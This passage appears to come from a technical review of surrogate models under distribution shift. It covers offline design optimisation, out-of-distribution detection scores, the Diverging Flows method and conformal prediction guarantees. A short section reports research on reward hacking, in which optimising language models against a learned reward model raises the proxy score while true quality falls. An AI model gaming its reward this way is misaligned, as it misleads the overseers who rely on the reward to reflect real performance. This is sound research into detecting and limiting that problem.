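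| Hopper controller | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 | 0.222 | 0.243 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 | 0.471 | 0.469 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 | 0.645 | 0.616 |

The conservative model greatly improved results on the three robot tasks, where plain search did badly, but worsened them on the two tasks where plain search already beat the data. Its results also depended less on the number of search steps, whereas plain search could do well at a carefully chosen number and then get worse with more steps. On Ant and Hopper, the conservative model's median proposal was still worse than the best known design.

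The drawback is clearer for DNA than for superconductors. The DNA scores come from measurements of every possible sequence, but the "true" superconductor scores come from a second learned model. Plain search may have done well on superconductors partly by finding designs that both models score too highly.

*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) argues that a search can exploit a surrogate far from the data even when the surrogate predicts a whole distribution, so it adds an explicit penalty for low-density regions. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) scores each sequence using both the disagreement among several surrogates and the sequence's plausibility under a model trained on a large collection of natural sequences.

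Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, tested an uncertainty penalty on real antibodies. They predicted binding strength with a Gaussian process, which returns a mean and a standard deviation that usually grows with distance from the training data. One search maximised the mean, and the other maximised the mean multiplied by a weight, minus the standard deviation. They made the top 48 antibodies from each search. Cells produced too little of the unpenalised designs for the researchers to measure their binding. Cells successfully produced almost all the penalised designs, and five of these bound more strongly than anything in the training data.

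This was a large practical gain, but it doesn't show that the surrogate's binding predictions were wrong. The surrogate predicted only binding, and staying near known antibodies also preserved the ability of cells to produce them. In a separate computer test on fluorescent proteins, the penalty kept the search closer to the data, but the brightness of the top 128 designs did not differ significantly between the two searches. The brightness values in that test came from a learned model.

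### Using several models

Averaging the predictions of several surrogates reduces errors that differ between them. Taking a low prediction, such as the minimum, also penalises candidates on which the surrogates disagree. In tests by Trabucco and colleagues, using five networks raised the median score for all three robots. The average did about as well as the minimum, so most of the gain came from using several networks rather than from taking the lowest prediction.

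The protein experiment led to a similar conclusion. Fahlberg and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their predictions were similar for proteins within two mutations of the natural one but diverged for more distant proteins. Searches using the networks' median or 5th-percentile prediction produced much better binders than searches using a single network. The most distant working design, with 20 mutations, came from the 5th-percentile search.

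However, the ensembles only matched the linear model and the fully connected network, each of which needed one set of weights. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same error, and taking the average or minimum of their predictions will not remove it. This may be why the median Ant design from five networks scored only about a third as high as the best known design.

### Limiting how far the search may move

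A designer can also stop the search from going beyond a chosen distance from the training data. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) did this in a search for cancer drugs with three desirable properties, each predicted by a separate model. A molecule scored zero unless it was similar enough to at least one molecule in each model's training data.

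Without the limit, the predicted properties improved while the molecules became very different from both the training data and known drugs. With the limit, the predicted properties still improved, and the molecules shared a characteristic structure with known drugs of this type. The search also produced an approved drug, although the researchers had removed approved drugs of this type from the training data. They did not test the new molecules in a laboratory, so the evidence that the limit improved real properties is indirect.

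If all three limits are strict, there may be no molecule that satisfies them, so the method repeats the whole design process with different limits to find a good combination. The final limits were minimum similarities of 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For language models, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty stopped the optimisation earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The theory by Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from roughly ten times as many responses.

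A limit on the search helps only if the harmful errors lie beyond it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small model whose true rewards are known exactly. The average true reward starts at 0.31. When the surrogate gives rare, bad outputs too high a score, optimisation raises the true reward to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40, so stopping early works well. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. A search restricted to a small family of changes reaches a true reward of 0.60 in the first case but only 0.04 in the second, where its surrogate score is 0.87.

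### Buying fresh labels

More measurements improve the surrogate, but the returns can diminish quickly. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the later decline. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

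Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much any method can gain from a given number of comparisons. If every response is relevant to every prompt, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. Their analysis covers only comparisons chosen in advance, not labels collected during the search on the candidates it currently prefers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less.

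Fresh labels can also test whether a surrogate is safe to use in a search. Suppose it badly overestimates one candidate in 1,000. A test on 100 random candidates has a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one overestimated candidate and may well select it. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend running the search repeatedly and measuring the candidates it selects. They warn against adding the surrogate's predictions to these measurements, because its errors could then look like evidence that it is accurate.

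The audit was tested on three design tasks with known answers, including choosing training settings and choosing neural network architectures. Each round of the audit needed two true evaluations, one of the surrogate's winner and one of a fresh candidate. Across 432 trained surrogates, the ranking from a 120-round audit had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the ranking by search performance, depending on the task and data. For rankings by R², the correlation was as low as 0.33.

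Whether using a surrogate reduces the number of true evaluations, once the audit is counted, depends on the task. If the designer must prove which candidate on a fixed list is best, and measuring one gives no information about the others, the designer must measure every candidate and the surrogate saves no evaluations. If the designer only needs new candidates above a quality threshold, a surrogate can greatly reduce the number of evaluations. In the experiments, a campaign for 100 designs needed 14 times fewer true evaluations than a search without a surrogate, even counting those used for training and the audit. A new audit is needed whenever the surrogate is retrained or the pool of candidates changes.

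## Tests of methods that detect unfamiliar inputs

Auditing a surrogate requires true evaluations, which are often unavailable when a user needs a prediction. A detection score, which is meant to be higher for unfamiliar inputs, requires only the input and one or more trained models. The detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually report a score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

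A high AUROC means that the score separates the unfamiliar inputs in the test from the familiar ones, but the model's predictions for the unfamiliar inputs may still be accurate. If the laboratory's model has the exact formula, for example, an alarm at a reading of 60 is correct because the input is unfamiliar, even though the prediction has no error.

### Distance to the training inputs

The most direct score is the distance from a new input to the nearest training input. The bounds for single inputs grow with this distance, so a larger distance means a weaker guarantee. Choosing the units is difficult because a difference of 5 in temperature is not comparable with a difference of 5 in rainfall, and some variables hardly affect the answer.

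Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a "dissimilarity index" for environmental maps, where a model learns from field measurements at some places and predicts everywhere else. Their method rescales each variable to have a standard deviation of 1 over the training data and multiplies it by its importance in the trained model. The index is the distance from a new point to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between training points. In their example, these distances are 2.46 and 2.29, so the index is 1.07.

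The "area of applicability" contains all inputs whose index is below a threshold. The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which a modeller divides the data into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others. The method calculates each training point's index using the nearest point from another group, then sets the threshold so that 95% of these values are below it. The model's average error inside the area should then be similar to its cross-validation error.

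Meyer and Pebesma chose 95% after simulating 972 mapping tasks with known answers. In one task with 50 training points, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The index correlated with the true error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the disagreement between its trees did not match the pattern of errors.

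The method has since changed. *waywiser* (2023), a software paper, gives the published threshold as the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points near each new input, because one isolated training point nearby is enough to make the index low.

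The simulated tasks favoured the index because the answer was a clear function of the variables, so gaps in the data caused most of the errors. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship where the variables predict the answer poorly, and they note that a high index does not necessarily mean a large error.

Importance weights can also make the index miss a problem. In the example where a simulator understated the instrument's error, the posterior moved because the network responded slightly to an irrelevant variance. That variance would have an importance weight close to zero, so it would barely affect the index.

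Another common score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input is from the training mean, in units of the data's spread in each direction. It works well for the instrument with two displays. The training pairs have no spread at right angles to their diagonal line, so even a small deviation from the line gives a very large distance. The score fails if the valid inputs form a circle. The centre of the circle is an invalid input, but it is also the training mean, so its distance is zero, lower than that of any valid input. The distance to the nearest training point would detect this input.

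### Distance inside the network

Two pictures of the same object can differ in most of their thousands of pixel values, so many detectors measure distance between features, the values in one of a network's last layers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this cannot work reliably, because training does not push a network to learn features that its task does not need.

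One experiment tested whether the Mahalanobis distance between features could detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar to a classifier trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier was not trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so it computed similar features for both.

The same thing can happen with the two displays. The trained linear model's only feature is the sum of the two numbers. This sum is 0 for both the invalid input (1, −1) and the ordinary input (0, 0), so a detector that uses the feature cannot tell them apart.

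Li and colleagues trained a second classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much information the features contain. Even with unfamiliar images in its training data, this classifier could not fully separate the two groups in the hardest tests. Its error was still more than 5% for the largest network they tried. The usual Mahalanobis distance did worse because it also counts many irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the most useful features differed between sets of unfamiliar images, so a user could not choose them in advance.

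### Disagreement within an ensemble

Models trained on the same data often disagree on inputs far from it, as the networks in the protein experiment did, so their disagreement can serve as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The spread of a single model's predicted distribution instead measures how ambiguous an input is. The instrument's posterior has variance 1/2 for every reading, so its spread does not show that a reading of 60 is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in image classifiers, which were uncertain about familiar photographs containing several objects but labelled unfamiliar striped textures as confidently as familiar images.

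How much the models disagree depends partly on choices unrelated to their error. Suppose that five linear models of the two-display instrument start from random weights. Training changes both of a model's weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. At (1, −1), each model's prediction equals this difference. The five models therefore agree on a centre near 0 if their starting weights are all close to zero, but disagree widely if those weights vary widely. The correct centre is 0.5 in both cases when the first display is right and the second is faulty.

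Li and colleagues also argue that disagreement of this kind becomes less useful as the training set grows, because more data leave less doubt about the model's weights. They showed this with a classifier that kept a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer, whose detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the number of familiar training images grew. The argument applies when the data can determine the weights. That isn't the case in the two-display example, so the models would still disagree at (1, −1) after a billion training pairs.

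In a September 2026 experiment, ensemble members made largely the same errors even on familiar inputs. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) describes the ensemble, which predicted the stress in a structure from the load on it using several neural network architectures and a method without a neural network. The errors of any two of the networks had a correlation of at least 0.86, and the models shared about 90% of the average squared error. Disagreement between the models reflects only the remaining error, and it had a correlation of 0.08 with the actual error. A score based on distance from the training loads had the same correlation. The paper attributes most of the shared error to inaccuracies in the simulations that supplied the data, which no score based on the input could predict.

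### Likelihood

A generative model of the inputs gives each input a probability density, or likelihood. A low likelihood can indicate an unfamiliar input, but unfamiliar inputs sometimes receive higher likelihoods than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They also proved that this would happen for one kind of normalizing flow whatever its weights.

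One explanation for high likelihoods on unfamiliar inputs is that the densest point of a distribution can be unlike any of its samples. Take 100 independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is highest when all of them are zero, where it is about 5 × 10²¹ times the density of a typical sample. But almost every sample is between 8 and 12 units from that point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether likelihoods are typical of the training data, and treats unusually high values as suspicious too. The test detected several of the difficult image sets.

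Another explanation is that likelihood depends strongly on how simple an image is. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images had higher likelihoods, and that correcting the score with an estimate of complexity greatly improved detection.

A worse model of the familiar data can give a better detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Likelihood under the correct model of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred very far to the left fits the familiar data badly but gives an AUROC of 0.92, because its likelihood falls steadily from left to right across the data. This advantage depends on the unfamiliar inputs lying to the right, which a user seldom knows.

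A further problem is that a conditional model learns how probable an output is for a given condition, but not how probable the condition is. For the perfect model of the instrument, the density of a sample under its own posterior depends only on the noise z, so it has the same distribution for a reading of 60 as for a reading of 0. This likelihood score therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even though the model has no error.

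### Why smoothness hides invalid inputs

Tsakonas and colleagues give a mathematical argument for their claim that smooth flow matching models hide invalid conditions. For each condition, they consider the average squared difference between the learned velocity and the straight-line velocity x₁ − x₀ used in training. This "transport energy excess" could serve as a warning if it were low for valid conditions and high for invalid ones.

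The excess provably cannot rise quickly as the condition changes. If the velocity changes by at most K per unit of condition and has size at most M, and the straight-line velocity has size U, then the excess changes by at most 2K(M + U) per unit. The proof factors a difference of two squares into a difference, which is at most K per unit of condition, and a sum, which is at most 2(M + U). With K = 0.5 and M = U = 2, moving the condition by 0.01 changes the excess by at most 0.04, even if the move makes the condition invalid.

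This limit is strict only close to the valid conditions, and the theorem doesn't show that K is small. Tsakonas and colleagues base that claim on other research into the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth functions. The excess is not zero even for valid conditions, because the learned velocity is an average over many possible targets.

The same conflict arises with other scores. Any score that rises by 1 between a valid condition and an invalid one 0.1 away must have a slope of at least 10 somewhere between them, but the bound for single inputs is stronger when the generator changes slowly with the condition. If the generator itself has to produce the warning, making invalid inputs detectable can therefore weaken the guarantee for valid inputs nearby. A separate detector avoids this because its steepness does not affect the predictions.

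Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain on a set of unrelated images, a method called outlier exposure. Compared with an ordinary classifier, it was better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy was more than 10% lower on altered images of familiar objects, which also differed from the training images.

### How Diverging Flows works

Tsakonas and colleagues' method, Diverging Flows, trains a flow matching model to take an inefficient path when the condition is invalid. It adds two losses to the usual one. Let u be the straight-line velocity, v the learned velocity under a valid condition and v′ the learned velocity under an invalid one. The first loss is

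max(0, |u − v| − |u − v′| + m),

where m is a chosen margin. Suppose that v is 0.2 from u, v′ is 0.5 from u and the margin is 1. The loss is then 0.7, and training pushes v′ away until it is at least 1.2 from u. After that the loss is zero, so there is no reason to push further. The second loss has the same form but compares directions instead of distances, using 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the velocities.

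The training data contain no invalid conditions, so the method creates them. It starts from a valid condition and changes every number in small steps, in the direction that most increases the ordinary flow matching loss. No number can move more than a set distance from its starting value. Under ordinary training, this search produced points scattered loosely around the valid conditions. With the two new losses, the points gradually traced the edge of the valid region, because each round of training made the loss steeper there.

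The detection score measures how far a sample's path bends. After generating a sample, the method draws a straight line from the starting noise to the finished sample. At each of about 50 time steps, it takes the average absolute difference between the actual position and the position on the line, then adds up these averages. For example, if a path in one dimension starts at 0 and ends at 2, the line is at 1 halfway through, so a path that is at 1.5 then contributes 0.5 for that step. Paths for valid conditions also bend somewhat, so the method sets its threshold from held-out valid conditions, using conformal prediction to limit the rate of false alarms. Calculating the score adds about 0.8% to the computation needed to generate a sample.

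Tsakonas and colleagues prove that a path must bend if its velocity differs enough from the constant velocity that would join the same two endpoints. However, their losses compare the velocity with the training target u, not with that constant velocity. A fast, straight path in the wrong direction could satisfy both margins for a given training pair and still score zero. The evidence that invalid conditions produce bent paths therefore comes from the experiments.

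The model also has to become steep to satisfy the margins. In the weather experiment, the condition was a map of 4,096 temperatures, the radius was 0.1 and the margin was 100. An altered map is at most 6.4 from the original in straight-line distance, so the velocity must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 16 in the condition.

### Results on spirals, temperatures and digits

The table gives the AUROC of each score. The "path score" column gives results for the same bending score on an ordinary flow matching model, which tests whether the new training is necessary. The ensemble consists of three ordinary models.

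| Task | Unfamiliar conditions | Likelihood | Path score | Ensemble | Diverging Flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate points on a spiral | Points off the spiral | 0.49 | 0.50 | Not tested | 0.98 |
| Predict the next ten points on a spiral | Points off the spiral | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.998 |
| Forecast temperature six hours ahead (ERA5) | Maps with added hotspots | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
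| Turn handwritten digits into house numbers | Pictures of clothing | 0.53 | 0.53 | Not tested | 0.96 or 0.99 |
| Turn handwritten digits into house numbers | Handwritten Japanese characters | 0.52 | 0.51 | Not tested | 0.86 or 0.89 |

For the digits, the lower figure is for invalid examples found by the search, and the higher is for examples made by distorting or erasing parts of digits. The Japanese characters are harder to detect than clothing because their strokes are similar to those of digits. An AUROC of 0.86 means the score ranks about one pair in seven in the wrong order.

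With a threshold set to accept 95% of valid temperature maps, the method missed 1.6% of the maps with hotspots. Its forecasts for valid maps had a mean squared error of 0.00082, about the same as the 0.00081 of an ordinary flow. The steeper velocity weakened the theoretical guarantee but did not noticeably harm the forecasts. The ensemble had the lowest error, 0.00067, but it requires three models, and its AUROC varied more between training runs.

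DiffPath, which trains a separate diffusion model on the valid conditions and examines its sampling paths, had higher detection scores overall than Diverging Flows. It reached 0.993 on the hotspots, 0.991 on clothing and 0.929 on Japanese characters. The advantage of Diverging Flows is that one model both makes predictions and detects unfamiliar inputs.

The results depended heavily on the invalid examples used in training. On the spiral prediction task, replacing the search with random points lowered the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.66. On the temperature maps, the image distortions that had worked best for digits gave only 0.73. Increasing the search radius from 0.1 to 0.8 gave 0.64, and reducing the margin from 100 to 10 gave 0.67. The forecasts stayed accurate under all these settings, so a user could not detect a poor choice from forecast accuracy. Tsakonas and colleagues recommend a radius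 between 0.07 and 0.2, but a user without examples of the expected anomalies cannot check whether the recommendation suits a new problem.

### What the test anomalies leave out

The researchers made the weather anomalies by adding patches of heat to historically cold regions. The resulting maps break the usual relations between neighbouring temperatures, so they are off the surface of valid inputs. The researchers also gave the weather model random noise and pictures of digits, clothing and Japanese characters, and the AUROC was 1.000 for each. These tests are relevant to detecting faulty sensors, corrupted files and deliberate alterations.

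Unlike the added hotspots, an unprecedented storm or heatwave is something the atmosphere can produce. Tsakonas and colleagues mention the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones as a reason for their work, but their experiments do not include a similar case. A direct test would withhold the strongest events from training and measure whether the score rises when they appear. The hotspots cannot replace this test, because a detector could flag a patch by its artificial edges and still miss a physically consistent extreme.

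The training procedure could also make the method reject valid maps. The temperature scale runs from about 210 to 313 kelvin, so a radius of 0.1 allows changes of up to about 5°C at each point. The method treats every map the search produces as invalid, but real weather can also differ from the training maps by 5°C. A threshold based on ordinary valid maps limits the average false-alarm rate, but the rate could be much higher for rare, valid weather.

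None of these tests compares the score with the size of the forecast error. For a map with an added hotspot, there is no observed outcome to check the forecast against, because the atmosphere was never in that state. The tests measure whether the model can detect a change to its input, but not whether the score differs between good and bad forecasts of unfamiliar weather.

### Whether the scores track error

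Several studies of scientific surrogates have compared unfamiliarity scores with prediction errors. In a search for materials with extreme electronic properties, *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) found that predictions became less accurate, and their error bars less reliable, farther from the training data. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review, describes a similar link between low training-data density and errors in models of the forces between atoms. In that case, the density score also correlated closely with disagreement within an ensemble.

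Uncertainty that grows away from the training data is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because a designer can build in the growth. *SPARC* (2026) multiplies a materials model's predicted standard deviation by a factor between one and four that depends on distance from the data. The average standard deviation was 2.19 times its usual value for materials at one end of the range of cobalt levels and 1.41 times at the other. The paper warns that a large ratio is not evidence of good calibration unless the errors and the coverage of the intervals support it.

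A score based only on the input also misses differences in how hard the task is. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, give an example with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The correct answer varies slowly for negative inputs and oscillates rapidly for positive ones. A network learned the slow part well but returned values near the average for the fast part. The input density is the same on both sides, so it does not reflect this difference in accuracy.

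One method trains a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct answers, then calculates the likelihood of a new input together with the surrogate's prediction. In tests on several kinds of fluid flow, the likelihood of the input alone did not correlate with the error, and one set of flows had both the highest likelihoods and large errors. The likelihood of the pair separated large errors from small ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was also 0.99 for humidity forecasts on continents outside the training region, 0.94 for waves and 0.81 for outlining brain tumours in scans.

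Other scores also worked well once they included the prediction. One based on the curvature of the diffusion model's sampling path had an average AUROC of 0.93 across the tasks, compared with 0.95 for likelihood, and did slightly better than likelihood on humidity. Including the prediction seems to matter more than the choice of score. But the likelihoods are not comparable between surrogates, since one network had higher likelihoods than two others and also larger errors.

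Raonić and colleagues support their score with an approximate argument that, for inputs from the training distribution, the error is usually at most a small number divided by the density of the pair. For instance, if the average error is 0.0001, at most 1% of training inputs can have an error above 0.01, whatever their density. An unfamiliar input comes from another distribution, so the argument doesn't guarantee a limit on its error. They describe the relation as heuristic, and the evidence for it is experimental.

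Knowing the equation can make the score more specific. In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, Dong and Cheng (2026) study surrogates for a class of physical equations whose inputs are combinations of slow and fast waves. They split the error into the surrogate's inaccuracy at each frequency and the amount of that frequency in the input. An unusual combination of frequencies therefore raises no alarm if the surrogate handles those frequencies well. Their estimate predicted the error in four controlled experiments, including some with frequencies outside the training range, where overall accuracy scores could be misleading.

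*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, November 2026) measured novelty and error on the same inputs. It tested networks that predict how quickly an instability grows at the edge of the plasma in a fusion reactor. The networks were trained on simulations of plasmas with less triangular cross-sections and tested on 11,664 simulations with more triangular ones. The average error rose only from 0.0083 to 0.0106, so the networks still predicted most of the unfamiliar plasmas well.

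Disagreement among five networks detected the new shapes with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.73 for the Mahalanobis distance. In a follow-up analysis that was not part of the registered plan, Vakhshouri tested how well disagreement predicted errors, defined as cases where the true value was outside the surrogate's stated 90% interval. Disagreement predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.86, much better than it detected the new shapes.

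The alarm was still weak because of its threshold, which was set to give about 1% false alarms on familiar plasmas. It flagged only 2% of the new ones. The predictor was wrong on 92% of those flagged cases, but it was wrong on about 15% of all the new cases, so the alarm caught roughly one in eight of its errors. Adding the distance alarm raised the share of new cases flagged to 22.7%. Together the two alarms caught about 60% of the errors, but the predictor had been right on about 60% of the cases they flagged.

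Disagreement among the networks revealed one problem that a simple range check missed. For a plasma from DIII-D, an American research reactor, overall measurements such as size and current were all within the training range, but the networks disagreed strongly. The pressure was more concentrated at the centre of the plasma than in the training simulations. No correct answer was available for this plasma, so the result supports using disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs but does not measure the surrogate's error.

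Vakhshouri also withdrew an earlier result from a conference abstract, which had reported a correlation of 0.69 between disagreement and error for a related surrogate. One of the networks had not finished training when the ensemble was scored. With all the networks fully trained, the correlation on familiar inputs was about zero. The unfinished network had probably produced both large errors and large disagreement, which made disagreement appear to predict error.

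## Safeguards with a stated guarantee, and fallback to a trusted model

A detection score ranks inputs, but the user still has to choose the score at which to stop trusting a prediction and decide what to do instead. Several methods make these choices with a mathematical guarantee about the outcome. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the inputs. As inputs move away from the training data, some of these methods become wrong without warning, while others return intervals too wide to be useful or give no prediction.

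### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into an interval that contains the true answer at a chosen rate. The most common version is split conformal prediction. For the laboratory's instrument and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. The laboratory trains its model and then stops changing it.
2. It collects 99 new pairs of X and a reading, known as the calibration set. For each pair it computes a score, such as the distance between X and the centre of the predicted posterior.
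3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, q.
4. For a new reading, it reports the interval from q below the predicted centre to q above it.

If the model is perfect, q is about 1.16, so a reading of 2 gives an interval from −0.16 to 2.16.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). The new case also has a score, although the laboratory cannot compute it without knowing X. Suppose the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. If so, it is no larger than q, and X lies in the interval.

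This argument does not require an accurate model, but a poor model gives less useful intervals. The guarantee holds on average over readings, so a model that always returns the prior satisfies it and also passes the common calibration check.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 pairs, the coverage (the rate at which the intervals contain the answer) has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies stronger guarantees that hold for most calibration sets. For example, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives coverage of at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets.

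Exchangeability holds if the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from one distribution. It fails if the readings in use come from a different distribution than the calibration readings. Suppose the laboratory calibrates a model with centre y/2 on readings between −3 and 3, and the truth is family A, whose posterior centre rises steeply beyond 3. At a reading of 6, the method does not widen the interval, which is 3 ± 1.16. The posterior is centred on 7.5, so the interval contains X about once in a million cases. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that conformal intervals control neither coverage at a fixed input nor extrapolation beyond the calibration data.

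### Thresholds for refusing inputs

Diverging Flows uses the same ranking argument to set the threshold of a detection score. The laboratory computes the score for 99 valid conditions and refuses any new condition whose score exceeds the 95th smallest. It then refuses a new valid condition with probability at most 5%.

This guarantee does not cover invalid conditions, because the calibration set contains none. A random detection score would satisfy the guarantee and catch 5% of invalid conditions, while a score that is always lower for invalid conditions than for valid ones would satisfy it and catch none. Only experiments can measure how many invalid conditions a threshold catches. In the fusion tests, for instance, the disagreement alarm missed nearly all the unfamiliar plasmas.

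The limit on refusals also depends on exchangeability. When the score is a reading's distance from 0, the instrument's threshold is about 2.8. If the readings in use are valid but centre on 3, the laboratory refuses more than half of them.

### Weighting the calibration data

Tibshirani and colleagues extend conformal prediction to covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer does not. Their method weights each calibration case by the density of its input in use divided by its density in training. It weights the new case the same way and treats its score as infinite, because the true score is unknown. The interval uses the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the weighting widens the intervals if difficult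 inputs become more common and narrows them if easy inputs do.

Suppose 99 calibration cases each have weight 1 and the new case has weight w. With w = 1, the method uses the 90th smallest score, as before. With w = 5 it uses the 94th, and with w = 11 the largest. Above 11, more than 10% of the total weight is at infinity, so the interval becomes infinite. The user can see this failure, whereas the unweighted method's interval stays narrow however unusual the input is.

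Infinite intervals can be common even under a moderate shift. If the instrument's readings centre on 2 in use instead of 0, with the same spread, the weight of a reading y is exp(y − 1). With 99 calibration cases whose weights add up to their expected total of 99, every reading above 3.4 gets an infinite interval, and about 16% of readings in use are that high. An infinite interval always contains X, so these cases count as successes towards the guaranteed 90%. With 999 calibration cases, the threshold rises to 5.7 and the share of infinite intervals falls to about 0.4%.

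In Tibshirani and colleagues' experiment, a linear model predicted the noise from aircraft wing sections, using a dataset of 1,503 measurements. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered an average of 90.2% of unshifted test cases and 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting the calibration cases raised coverage on shifted data to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits because the weights reduced the effective number of calibration cases. The researchers created the shift by resampling the original data, so they knew the exact weights and every test input came from the original dataset. A user would usually have to estimate the weights.

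Some theoretical guarantees weaken faster than the method does. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Any bound based on the largest weight effectively divides the size of the calibration set by about 21. The usual formula for the effective number of cases reduces it by only about a sixth, because the region contains about 1% of the inputs seen in deployment.

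More data cannot help where the training density is zero, because computing the weight would require dividing by zero. *KMM-CP* (2026), which presents a more recent weighting method, states the same condition. If the laboratory discards all readings beyond ±3, weighted conformal prediction has no valid weight for a reading of 6.

### Allowing for a bounded shift

A guarantee can cover inputs outside the data if it assumes a limit on how far cases move instead of comparing densities. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) allow every case to move slightly, changing its score by at most ε, and a fraction ρ of cases to change completely. For a 90% target, the interval uses the calibration score at level 90% + ρ, plus ε, with a small correction for the number of calibration cases.

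For a perfect model of the instrument, ε = 0.2 and ρ = 5% widen the interval from ±1.16 to ±1.59. Without the widening, a shift of this size could lower coverage from 90% to 78%. If ρ is 10% or more, no finite interval can guarantee 90%, because the shift could give a tenth of the cases arbitrarily large scores.

When ρ is zero, the shift is bounded in W∞, the greatest distance that any probability mass has to move. Long and colleagues also compare these two kinds of shift and note that the user must know the size of the shift in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the version with both ε and ρ to plan safe motion in changed environments.

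Far from the data, ε has to come from assumptions about smoothness. Suppose the laboratory has readings only between −3 and 3, and assumes that the posterior stays a bell curve of the same width whose centre moves by at most 2 per unit of reading. The model's centre moves by 1/2 per unit, and the true centre could move in the opposite direction, so between 3 and 6 the gap between them can grow by 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. With ε = 7.5, the interval at a reading of 6 runs from −5.7 to 11.7. It has at least 90% coverage under both family A and family B, but it is more than seven times as wide as the original interval. Its coverage also depends on the assumed limit of 2, which the laboratory cannot check beyond 3 with its calibration data.

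Aolaritei and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their image classification experiments. In theory, ε is the amount of noise in the image multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the score. They found that a Lipschitz constant estimated from data was too loose to be useful, so they set the constant to 2 by hand. Coverage was valid in their tests with this value, but the theorem's assumption may not hold. *CalPro* (2026), which predicts intervals for protein structures, describes coverage bounds based on Lipschitz constants and Wasserstein distances as vacuous for deep networks.

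Their test of a real shift used photographs of wild animals from cameras in new locations. Suitable values of ε and ρ gave 90% coverage with sets of about 7 of the 182 possible labels. However, the researchers found these values by mapping coverage on the new photographs, which requires the correct labels. They call for methods that estimate both values automatically.

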